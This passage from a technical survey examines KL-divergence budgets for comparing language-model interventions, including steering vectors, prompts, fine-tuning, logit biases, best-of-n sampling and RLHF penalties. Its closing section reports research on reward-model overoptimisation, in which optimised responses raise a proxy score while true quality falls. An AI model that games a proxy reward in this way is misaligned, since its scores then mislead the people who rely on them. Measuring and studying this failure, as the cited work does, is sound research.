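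In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steer AI agents with vectors drawn from past attempts at similar tasks. From a fixed list of strengths, they pick the largest that keeps KL(base‖edited) at or below a threshold. This caps the divergence and gives more sensitive contexts weaker steering. They describe the method as a simplified version of Scalena and colleagues' rule, although it adjusts strength in the opposite direction. Testing the candidate strengths took 130 milliseconds, compared with 71 milliseconds to process the prompt.

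Capping the KL divergence at each token does not equalise the average across tokens. One steering vector may reach the cap at nearly every token, while another reaches it at only a few and has almost no effect elsewhere, perhaps because the largest strength tried is too weak. Two methods with the same cap are matched only if their average divergences are also similar.

### Prompts

When the intervention is a prompt, the edited model is the same model with a longer input. To measure the KL of an instruction such as "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge", one runs the model twice on the same question and response, once with the instruction in front and once without it. Each run gives a next-token distribution at every token of the response, and the KL between the two distributions measures the instruction's effect at that position. The calculation leaves out the instruction's own tokens because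 they have no counterpart in the other run. Scalena and colleagues point out that earlier work used similar comparisons to detect when a model uses its context.

Prompts therefore satisfy the first premise, but they are difficult to tune. An experimenter can write twenty versions of an instruction, measure the KL of each and keep the one closest to the budget, but none may be close, and a weaker wording may change what the instruction means. It is simpler to measure one prompt's KL, use that as the budget, and tune a steering vector or a fine-tuned model to match it.

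It is also possible to build a dial by mixing logits. At each token, software runs the model with and without the prompt and computes

mixed logits = logits without prompt + w · (logits with prompt − logits without prompt)

At a weight w of 0 the model ignores the prompt, at 1 it follows the prompt as usual, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. In the soup example, the prompt about small kitchens had a KL of 0.109 nats at w = 1. The KL falls to 0.050 at w = 0.7 and to 0.024, slightly less than a quarter of the full value, at w = 0.5. Adjusting w can match any budget up to the prompt's own KL, but it turns the prompt into a decoding-time edit that runs the model twice for every token. The outputs at w = 0.7 may not resemble those of any milder instruction.

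Some chat models have a default system prompt, a general instruction that the software inserts when the user supplies none. If the baseline run includes this default and the experimenter's instruction replaces it, the measured KL combines the effects of adding one instruction and removing another. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the default in both runs and adding the new instruction to it.

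Some researchers deliberately include a prompt in the reference model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how probable a steered model's responses are under the unsteered model when it has a system prompt requesting the desired trait. A steered model that behaves exactly like the prompted one then counts as undisturbed, even if it is far from the model without a prompt. The measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens, which on average equals KL(edited‖base) plus the edited model's own entropy, or unpredictability. Repetitive output can therefore lower the score without bringing the steered model any closer to the prompted one.

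### Fine-tuning

For a fine-tuned model, we run the base and fine-tuned weights over the same text and compare their probabilities. Both models must use the same vocabulary. If fine-tuning added a token that the base model cannot produce, KL(edited‖base) is infinite wherever the fine-tuned model gives that token any probability. With LoRA, one copy of the model is enough, because switching off the added weights restores the base model.

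There are three common ways to adjust the KL of a fine-tuned model. The simplest is to save checkpoints during training, measure the KL of each and choose the one closest to the budget. Each checkpoint is a model that training produced, but the budget may fall between the KL values of two checkpoints. An early checkpoint is also not necessarily a weaker version of the last one. For example, a model may learn the format of its training examples before their content.

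The strength of fine-tuning can be varied continuously by scaling the weight difference. With base weights θ₀ and trained weights θ₁, one uses θ₀ + s(θ₁ − θ₀) and searches over s, as with a steering coefficient. For LoRA, this means multiplying the low-rank update by s. The square law applies again for small s, with the weight difference replacing the steering vector and a Fisher matrix for weights replacing the one for activations. However, the scaled weights never occurred during training, so a poor result at s = 0.4 may reflect the scaling rather than the fine-tuning method.

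A third option is to penalise KL during training, so that the model maximises its average reward minus λ times KL(edited‖base). The penalty weight λ is not itself a budget, as the best possible solution shows. Entesari and colleagues give it as

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp( R(y) / λ )

where R(y) is the reward for response y. Suppose that the whole response is one word from the soup example and that "saucepan" earns a reward of 1 and the other words nothing. The solution then has the same effect as a logit bias of 1/λ on "saucepan". A λ of 1 gives 0.109 nats, and a λ of 0.5 gives 0.474. If someone rescales the reward so that "saucepan" earns 10, a λ of 1 gives 1.607 nats. The same penalty weight can therefore produce very different amounts of KL with different reward models.

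*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing the weight after training, for models in which it can still be adjusted. The method tries different values on a sample of prompts until the average divergence from the reference model matches the budget. It needs only the prompts, not new human ratings. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the error takes four times as many.

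Entesari and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to steering. They optimise a separate vector for each position in a response, but penalise ½vᵀFv instead of the KL. This takes much less computation, because they can estimate F once from the unsteered model's responses and reuse it. They prove that the gradient of this substitute approaches that of the full response KL as the vectors shrink. They don't claim this accuracy for large vectors, so anyone comparing interventions at a stated budget would still have to measure the resulting KL.

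### Logit biases and sampling rules

The exact KL of a logit bias takes one line of arithmetic. For a bias b on a token with base probability p, the new probability is q = p·exp(b) / (1 − p + p·exp(b)), and

KL(edited‖base) = qb − ln(1 − p + p·exp(b))

Adding a bias of 2 to a token's logit produces a KL divergence of 0.41 nats if the token had a probability of 0.1, and 0.008 nats if it had a probability of 0.001. The divergence is also small when the token is already very likely, at 0.06 nats for a probability of 0.9. Because these probabilities depend on the text, the KL of a bias can only be computed for a specified text.

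*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a bias to control reading level, politeness and toxicity. At each step, the method takes the model's most likely tokens, picks those most typical of the target style in a labelled collection of texts, and adds the same bias to each. The formula still applies, with p as the combined probability of the favoured tokens. On reading level, accuracy peaked at a bias of 1.5, which gives a KL of 0.03 nats when p is 0.01, 0.20 nats when p is 0.1 and 0.22 nats when p is 0.5. Searching for the bias that gives a target average KL is as easy as searching for a steering coefficient and takes less compute, because the KL for every possible bias can be calculated from the base model's logits on a fixed text, with no further runs.

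Ordinary sampling settings also change the next-token distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, discards the rest and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1. This raises every kept token's probability by the same factor, so KL(edited‖base) is −ln of the total probability kept before rescaling. With a threshold of 0.9, the KL is at most about 0.105 nats. It is often lower, because tokens are kept whole and their combined probability can exceed the threshold. If the top token alone has a probability of 0.99, for example, the KL is only about 0.01 nats. KL(base‖edited) is infinite whenever any token is discarded.

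Lowering the temperature divides all the logits by a number below 1, which favours likely tokens. In the soup example, a temperature of 0.8 gives a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, gives −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats.

These divergences are large compared with many steering budgets. Azizi and colleagues limited their vector to 0.001 nats per token but sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which can add a hundred times as much divergence. Their budget is still valid because they measured the vector's effect on the model's probabilities before applying any sampling rule. But a comparison of steering with a decoding-time edit has to state which distribution counts as the base. If it is the raw distribution, the sampling settings use up part of the budget, and if it is the distribution after top-p sampling, a steering vector that lets one new token past the threshold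 makes KL(edited‖base) infinite. The practical solution is to compare interventions on the full distributions and apply the same sampling settings to all of them afterwards.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling chooses among complete responses, so no step of it produces an edited next-token distribution. One exists in principle, namely how often each token comes next among winning responses that begin in the same way. Estimating it would take a great many repetitions at every position. The KL over whole responses, by contrast, has a simple formula:

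KL(edited‖base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling by ranking all the responses the base model could write by their reward. Let u be the fraction that rank below a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. The KL is the average logarithm of that ratio among winners, which is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model or the prompt.

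The derivation treats the ranking as continuous, as if no response ever came up twice. Real responses have nonzero probabilities, so each occupies a stretch of the ranking in which every position corresponds to the same text. Merging outcomes can lower a KL but never raise it, as with merging the rare tokens into "other", so the formula is an upper bound. The bound is close when every individual response is improbable, as with long answers at ordinary temperatures, and loose when the model has only a few likely responses. For the one-word soup responses, with a reward model that prefers "ladle" to "saucepan" and "saucepan" to "pot", the true KL is 0.098 nats for n = 2, about half the bound. For n = 64 it is 2.29 nats, while the bound is 3.17. More draws can't raise the true KL above ln 10, or 2.30 nats, because the base model already writes "ladle" a tenth of the time.

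A method can also include selection without being named for it. Entesari and colleagues' procedure optimises steering vectors over several rounds, generates a batch of responses in each round, and returns the highest-reward response from any round. The penalty on the vectors limits the steering but does not account for this choice of response, so the KL of the text a user receives can be larger than the KL of the final steered model.

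Because n must be a whole number, best-of-n sampling cannot produce a budget between zero (n = 1) and its value at n = 2, which is at most 0.19 nats per response. Large budgets are impractical. A steering vector that averages 0.05 nats per token over its own 200-token responses totals 10 nats per response. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to match that, while 64 draws give at most 0.016 nats per token.

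## Fixed text versus the model's own text

When next-token KL is averaged over many positions, the choice of text can change the result fiftyfold and reverse the ranking of two interventions. This contradicts the second premise of the argument for KL budgets, which is that the choice makes no difference.

### Who writes the prefixes

A teacher-forced measurement computes the KL between the two models' predictions at each position of a text that the edited model did not write. The name comes from training, where a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted. A free-running measurement does the same calculation on text that the edited model wrote, so only the prefixes differ.

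The text for a teacher-forced measurement can come from the base model or from people. With the edited model's own text, that makes three sources of prefixes, and each works with either direction of KL. By the chain rule, the next-token KLs add up to a KL between whole responses only if the model named first wrote the prefixes:

| Who wrote the text | KL(edited‖base) at each token | KL(base‖edited) at each token |
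|---|---|---|
| Edited model | Adds up to the response KL(edited‖base) | No response KL |
| Base model | No response KL | Adds up to the response KL(base‖edited) |
| People | No response KL | No response KL |

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) proves the two identities and notes that the crossed pairings need not equal either response KL. The identities hold for sums over tokens, but averaging over the tokens in each response first does not give a fixed multiple of the response KL.

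KL averaged over a human-written corpus does not equal the KL between the two models' responses in either direction, because prefixes appear as often as people write them, not as often as either model would. A sentence in the corpus counts the same whether both models would write it often or neither would ever write it. Still, measuring on a corpus is repeatable and takes little compute, and it compares every intervention at the same positions, which helps when a search has to try many coefficients.

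Crossed pairings are common. Entesari and colleagues optimise steering against KL(edited‖base) but report this KL along text from the unsteered model, and they point out that this is not the response KL. By contrast, *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026), which studies models that write a rationale before choosing an action, defines its "teacher-forced KL" as KL(base‖edited) along the undisturbed response. If the base model sampled that response, the pairing is matched, except that the KL is divided by length.

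KL measured on a fixed corpus can detect even an edit that has little to do with the corpus. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), small student models learned to match the predictions of a teacher model with a preference for bears. They trained either on their own samples or on text from the Pile, a large public collection, using either forward or reverse KL. The students acquired the preference in all four combinations, so the teacher's predictions on ordinary text must have carried some trace of it.

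### A change that fixed text misses

Suppose a steering vector raises the probability that a model opens its answer with an apology from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If the answer does open with an apology, the vector also adds 0.2 nats of KL divergence at each of the next 100 tokens. Otherwise, it changes nothing after the first token.

The first token contributes

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) = 1.61 nats

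whoever writes the text. The later tokens contribute 20 nats to an apologetic answer and nothing to the others. Half of the edited model's answers are apologetic, so the free-running total is 1.61 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.6 nats. Only one in a hundred of the base model's answers is, so KL(edited‖base) on base text totals 1.61 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.8 nats.

Measuring on base text therefore misses more than four fifths of the divergence. The estimate is also unreliable, because a sample of 100 base responses has a 37 per cent chance of containing no apology, and the measurement then misses the later effect entirely.

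### A change that fixed text counts again and again

The opposite can happen with a prompt that asks for French. Suppose that at every position where the text is still in English, the prompted model switches to French with probability 0.5 and the base model with probability 0.01. After the switch, the two models have the same next-token probabilities.

Each English position again contributes 1.61 nats, so a fixed English text of 100 tokens gives a total of 161 nats. When the prompted model generates its own text, it soon switches out of English. It reaches the first position in English every time, the second half the time, the third a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of two positions and a free-running total of 3.2 nats. The fixed-text total is larger because each next token is English whatever the model would have written, so the same switch is counted at all 100 positions.

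The six possible measurements of this one prompt, over 100 positions, range from 1.3 to 161 nats:

| Who wrote the text | KL(edited‖base) | KL(base‖edited) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited model | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Base model | 102 | 40 |
| People, in English | 161 | 64 |

The base model in this example is unrealistic because it would switch to French in 63 per cent of its 100-token answers. A more realistic switching probability of 0.0001 gives 391 nats on the fixed text and 7.8 nats on the model's own text. The ratio is still 50 because it depends only on the number of English positions in each text.

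A less realistic assumption is that the prompt has an equally strong effect at every position. A page of English is strong evidence that more English will follow, so a real model may continue in English even when its prompt asks for another language. An experiment by Piskorz and colleagues suggests this. They trained small student models to match a teacher that was instructed to speak only Spanish, then used GPT-5 to check which language the students wrote in. Nearly all the set-ups produced Spanish. The exception was training on the student's own text with KL(student‖teacher), where the students mostly stayed in English. Piskorz and colleagues hypothesize that the teacher, reading an English prefix, still gave English continuations substantial probability despite its instructions, so the students could match it without changing language.

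If that is right, the KL of a language prompt is high at the start of an answer and much lower once the answer has begun in English. In the extreme case, where the prompt affects only the first token, fixed and free-running measurements would both give 1.6 nats. The figure of 161 assumes that the prompt's effect never weakens. Instructions that can take effect anywhere, such as one to mention a bridge, are probably closer to that case than instructions about language.

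### What this does to a ranking

The apology vector is 3.6 times as strong as the French prompt when each edited model generates its own text, but the French prompt is 56 times as strong as the apology vector on the base model's text. Both comparisons use KL(edited‖base), summed exactly over the vocabulary.

Matching the two interventions on fixed text does not solve the problem. Suppose an experimenter weakens the French prompt, for example by mixing logits, until its total KL on base text is also 1.8 nats. Its probability of switching to French at each English position is then about 0.042. When each modified model generates its own text, the weakened prompt totals 0.67 nats over 100 positions, while the apology vector still totals 11.6. The vector therefore has 17 times as much KL between whole responses, even though the two totals match on base text.

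The choice of text matters less when an edit is small over the whole response, because the two models then write similar prefixes. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities two distributions give to any event differ by at most the square root of half the KL. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 for every possible set of responses, the response KL must not exceed 0.02 nats. Over 200 tokens that is 0.0001 nats per token, 500 times less than the 0.05 that Kaneko and colleagues allowed. At 0.05 nats per token, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The prefixes may still be similar, but confirming this would require measurement.

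Premise 2 therefore does not hold in general. Two KL figures are comparable if they use the same direction and the same text, but they rank the interventions only on that text. Fixed text suits calibration, because the search for a coefficient needs the same positions every time. A claim about the responses users will receive also needs a measurement on text the model generates itself, which takes one batch per intervention once the coefficient is set.

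An intervention can also change the length of the model's own text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that one method for steering towards compassion lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high coefficients. On a fixed text, such a change shows up only as a lower probability of stopping at the few places where the text might have ended.

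### Exposure bias

Researchers first encountered this mismatch in training. A language model learns from text that people wrote but then has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. The resulting loss of quality is called exposure bias. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on image generation, traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some of the correct tokens during training with the model's own predictions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that errors compound because, after one wrong token, the model predicts every later token from a corrupted prefix.

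Researchers disagree about how much this matters for text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that such errors may do language models little harm, although its own audio model got considerably worse on every metric when it continued its own output. Studies of distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, have measured the effect with KL. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) sums KL(teacher‖student) along reference answers and along the student's own answers, and finds that the gap between the two totals grows with length. *DistillLens* (2026) uses Arora and colleagues' excess accumulated error metric, which gives the extra divergence along the student's own text as a percentage of the divergence expected without exposure bias.

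With deliberate edits, drift can reduce divergence as well as add to it, although these measures treat it only as an addition. In the worked examples, a similar percentage, calculated relative to KL(edited‖base) on base text, is +540 per cent for the apology vector and −97 per cent for the French prompt.

### Why free-running KL is hard to optimise

Measuring free-running KL only requires generating some text. Training against it is harder because each change to the model also changes the text on which the KL is measured.

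Entesari and colleagues work this out for their steering vectors, writing uₜ for the vector at position t. The gradient of the response KL with respect to uₜ has two parts:

average of F(uₜ)uₜ + average of [ ∇ ln q(yₜ | y₍<t₎) × Σₛ₍>t₎ ln( q(yₛ | y₍<s₎) / p(yₛ | y₍<s₎) ) ]

Both averages are over text from the steered model q, and p is the base model. The first part is the vector's direct effect on the prediction at position t. It has an exact formula, in which F is the Fisher information of the steered distribution. The second part is the vector's indirect effect through later tokens. To estimate it, we sample whole responses and multiply each one's gradient by the sum of its later log-ratios, which can vary widely between responses.

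The apology example shows how large the indirect part can be. Raising the chance of an apology from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.046 nats at the first token. It also puts another 1 per cent of answers in the state that adds 20 nats, which raises the average by a further 0.2 nats. A penalty that ignores later tokens counts less than a fifth of the total increase.

Entesari and colleagues' quadratic surrogate for the KL estimates F once, from the base model's text, and drops the indirect part. They bound the resulting error in the gradient. The bound shrinks with the square of the vectors' size, so halving all the vectors halves the gradient but cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound also adds up contributions from the vectors at all other positions, so it loosens as responses get longer. It covers the error in a single gradient, not the errors that build up over many rounds of optimisation.

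They then compared penalties on 100 prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. KL is the total of KL(edited‖base) per response along text from the base model, and reward is the score of the best response found:

| Penalty | Reward | KL on base text |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic surrogate | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| KL itself | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 |

The surrogate did better on both measures than the quantity it approximates. Entesari and colleagues do not claim to know why. The indirect part of the gradient may be noisy. The measurement may also favor the surrogate, which restrains the vectors on base text, the same kind of text used for the KL column. If the direct penalty instead used the steered model's text, as the response KL does, the KL column would not show how well the penalty worked on that text.

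Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one and found that full gradients, which include the indirect part, lowered the response KL faster than the best version without it. Techniques for reducing the noise helped further. They also tested the gradient of k3, a crossed pairing that lowers KL(base‖edited) along the edited model's text. Using it made little difference to the trade-off between reward and KL in a reinforcement learning run that stayed close to its starting point, but it made almost no progress in the distillation run, where the models were far apart.

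Removing some of the noise takes little compute. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the exact next-token KL from each sampled log-ratio before using it in the gradient. The correction leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes most noise at tokens where the two models disagree strongly. Training with it matched the accuracy of training on the full vocabulary in up to 57.7 per cent less time. The correction reduces only the noise from sampling the current token, and the gradient still leaves out that token's effect on later ones.

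### What the distillation study found

Piskorz and colleagues tested whether it matters that a student model trains on its own text. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the training objective along with the source of the text, so the team varied the text source, the direction of KL and the learning rate separately. They mostly used Llama students with 1 billion parameters and teachers with 8 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. A distillation loss has the same form as a KL penalty, with the teacher in place of the base model.

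The best average accuracy was 72 per cent on the students' own text and 73 per cent on the teachers'. The source mattered a great deal for one direction of KL, however. Accuracy on the medical task at the lower of two learning rates was:

| Training objective | Student's text | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| KL(teacher‖student) | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| KL(student‖teacher) | 69.3% | 5.7% |

The 5.7 per cent figure varied widely between runs, but the same pattern appeared on an arithmetic task. There, the researchers gradually shifted the source of the text from teacher to student, and also past both ends of that range. With KL(teacher‖student), accuracy stayed above 80 per cent throughout. With KL(student‖teacher), it fell sharply on text weighted towards the teacher.

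The gradients may explain this. For KL(teacher‖student), the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a small change in the mix of texts can change the average update only a little. For KL(student‖teacher), the gradient is weighted by the student's probability, so it almost vanishes for a token that has high probability under the teacher but that the student almost never produces. This gradient also contains a log-ratio with no upper limit, so a few unusual prefixes can dominate an update.

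Whether a pairing equals a response KL did not predict whether it trained well. Neither crossed pairing equals one, yet one reached 67.0 per cent and the other 5.7 per cent. The source of the text also did not explain how much the students forgot. Whoever wrote the text, average scores on unrelated tasks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15 points higher on a harder version of the arithmetic task, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

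These results concern which text is useful for training. A student can end up equally accurate on either kind of text even though its measured KL differs greatly between them, so the results do not support premise 2. They also come from small models and mostly from answers of about 100 tokens, which are too short for much drift to build up.

Early in some runs on the students' own text, KL(teacher‖student) became very small while the text turned largely incoherent. The two models agreed because both were choosing almost at random from the entire vocabulary. A low average KL along a model's own text can therefore mean that neither model can predict the text, so anyone who reports this average should also read some of the text, or at least report its entropy.

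### Which prompts, and how many tokens

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of prefixes. On neutral prompts, which are unrelated to the behaviour being changed, an ideal intervention would have a KL of zero, so any divergence is a side effect. On target prompts, the KL includes the intended change, so a high value may just mean that the intervention works.

Suppose a model is instructed to mention the Golden Gate Bridge whenever a question concerns San Francisco. The instruction produces a KL divergence of 0.4 nats per token on those questions and 0.001 on others, while a steering vector produces 0.05 on all questions. The instruction is then 8 times as strong as the vector on San Francisco questions, and the vector is 50 times as strong as the instruction on the rest. If one test question in ten concerns San Francisco, the instruction averages 0.041 nats and looks slightly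 weaker than the vector. If one in five does, it averages 0.081 and looks stronger. Because the average depends on the proportion of San Francisco questions, it is more informative to report the two groups separately.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) makes this separation when it compares a model's own responses with a teacher's as data for safety training. On benign prompts, using the model's own responses avoids the extra divergence that a teacher's would introduce. On harmful prompts, the model needs steering towards refusal, which also adds divergence, so either source can produce more divergence than the other.

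The last choice is the horizon, the number of tokens over which the measurement runs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues study the distortion of the next token only, and Luo and colleagues follow 16 tokens. The free-running totals for the two worked examples show what a short horizon can miss:

| Tokens counted | Apology vector | French prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 101 | 11.6 | 3.2 |

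At one token the interventions are tied, and at 16 the French prompt is slightly ahead. Only the long measurement shows that the vector keeps changing the text after the prompt has stopped doing so. Luo and colleagues state that their budget depends on the prompts, the horizon and the model's settings. Other studies' figures depend on them too, even when this is not stated.

*Drift No More?* (2025) gave a test model and a reference model the same conversation history, measured the KL between them at each turn, and found that this drift did not grow without limit. If the per-token KL under an intervention levels off, a horizon that reaches the plateau is long enough to estimate the per-token average, though the total for the response still rises with each token. Plotting per-token KL against position in a few long responses shows whether and where it levels off.

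## KL penalties in RLHF and the comparison with best-of-n sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the oldest use of a KL budget on language models. It led to the first direct test of premise 3, that equal KL means equal effect or at least equal damage. In that test, reinforcement learning (RL) and best-of-n sampling improved responses by different amounts at equal KL, and further optimisation started making responses worse sooner with one method than with the other. KL limits how much any method can gain, but many methods gain much less than the limit.

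Most KL figures in this literature are totals per response, not averages per token. They measure KL(edited‖base) on the edited model's own text.

### The penalty and its optimum

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations and trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then used RL to train the language model to maximise average reward minus β · KL(edited‖base). This is the penalised objective described earlier for fine-tuning, with β in place of λ.

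The penalty kept the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, since the reward model's scores might be unreliable on other text. The raters judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the stories coherent and on topic.

The best possible solution, again, reweights the base probabilities by exp(reward/β), which is called exponential tilting. Write p for the base model, q for any edited model, q* for the tilted distribution and Z for the sum of the reweighted probabilities before rescaling. Substituting q* into the definition of KL gives

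average reward under q − β · KL(q‖p) = β ln Z − β · KL(q‖q*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every q, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*. For any other model, the objective is lower by β times that model's KL from q*.

The same β can produce different KLs, even with the same reward model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, "making them hard to compare". In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β. At each update, the controller computed how far the KL was above or below the target, as a fraction of the target, and limited that fraction to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplied β by one plus a tenth of that fraction. With a target of 10 nats, β rose by 2 per cent per update when the KL was 12 nats or more, so doubling it took about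 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. Over 24 tokens, that is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, several times the budgets in the steering studies.

Developers now rarely use such controllers. According to RLHF Book, they tend to use a small fixed β or, often when training reasoning models, no KL penalty at all. Reasoning models often learn from answers that a program can check, and such checks are harder to exploit than a reward model. Several 2026 recipes for models that use tools also omit the penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. The developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

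These developers now worry more that, in long tasks, the model being updated can move away from the slightly older copy that generated its training data. Newer methods therefore limit that gap instead of the distance from the base model. Many developers still monitor KL from the base model, because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

### A ceiling on the gain

The same equation limits how much reward any method can gain from a given KL. Suppose that the rewards of the base model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then β ln Z equals μ + σ²/(2β). Dropping the last term of the equation, which can only lower the total, leaves an inequality for any edited model with a KL of K:

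gain in average reward ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, so we can choose the β that gives the tightest limit. That is β = σ/√(2K), at which both terms equal σ√(K/2), and therefore

gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2K)

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines. Exponential tilting reaches the ceiling exactly when rewards are normal. In that case, it shifts the whole reward distribution upwards without changing its standard deviation σ, and a shift of s has a KL of s²/(2σ²).

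Best-of-n sampling comes close to the ceiling. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two responses tie, and its gain is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution:

| n | KL in nats | Ceiling on the gain | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52σ | 2.34σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

The ceiling also gives the minimum KL needed for a given gain. Best-of-64 gains 2.34σ, which needs at least 2.75 nats, so it uses only about 0.4 nats more than the minimum.

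Real rewards may not be normally distributed. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the ceiling for any reward whose tails under the base model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Here σ is the standard deviation of the normal distribution that bounds the tails, which can be larger than the reward's own standard deviation. A better training algorithm cannot exceed the ceiling. A larger gain is possible only if the reward has heavier tails, and that gain may come from errors in the reward.

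The result also applies to behaviours that are either present or absent. For example, a response could get a reward of 1 if it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and 0 if it doesn't. For any reward between 0 and 1, σ is at most ½, so the ceiling becomes Pinsker's inequality, and the share of responses that mention the bridge can rise by at most √(K/2).

The ceiling does not guarantee any gain. An intervention can use 10 nats of KL divergence to change the model's spelling without changing the average reward.

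### The first test across methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared RL with best-of-n sampling on the same KL scale. The paper studied overoptimisation, in which a model's score from a reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses stops improving or falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward.

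The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by which one was better.
2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. They served as proxies for the gold reward, as an ordinary reward model serves as a proxy for human judgement.
3. RL and best-of-n sampling each optimised the responses of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy.
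4. The gold model scored the results at each level of KL.

One of the sample questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues fitted

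gold reward with best-of-n = d(a − b·d)

gold reward with RL = d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants that they estimated separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The RL formula cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

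Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, but they fall at different rates. Setting each formula to zero shows that best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL of its peak, and RL at about 7.4 times that of its own. RL also needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to start reducing it. At a given KL, best-of-n could therefore be past its peak while RL was still improving.

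Part of the reason is that KL grows differently in the two methods. In best-of-n sampling, it grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats. In RL without a KL penalty, each update starts from the model produced by the last one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Best-of-n made better use of KL, but the two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. RL at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher.

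Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is not a suitable measure for comparing how much optimisation different algorithms have done. They argued that a change to the model that is unrelated to the reward increases KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, and that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

The ceiling qualifies the second reason, because a small budget limits how much even the best possible change can raise the reward. If rewards are normally distributed, 0.125 nats per response can raise the average by at most half a standard deviation. Methods can still differ widely at the same budget. At 3.17 nats, one method could raise the average reward by 2.52 standard deviations, another could leave it unchanged, and a third could lower it.

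Gao and colleagues found KL useful within a single method. When they increased the size of the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The fitted constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model.

The main RL runs had no KL penalty, so their training objective did not discourage a large KL, which could make the comparison unfair to RL. Gao and colleagues also tried several penalties. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. It affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings, and they mostly used the default settings for their RL algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

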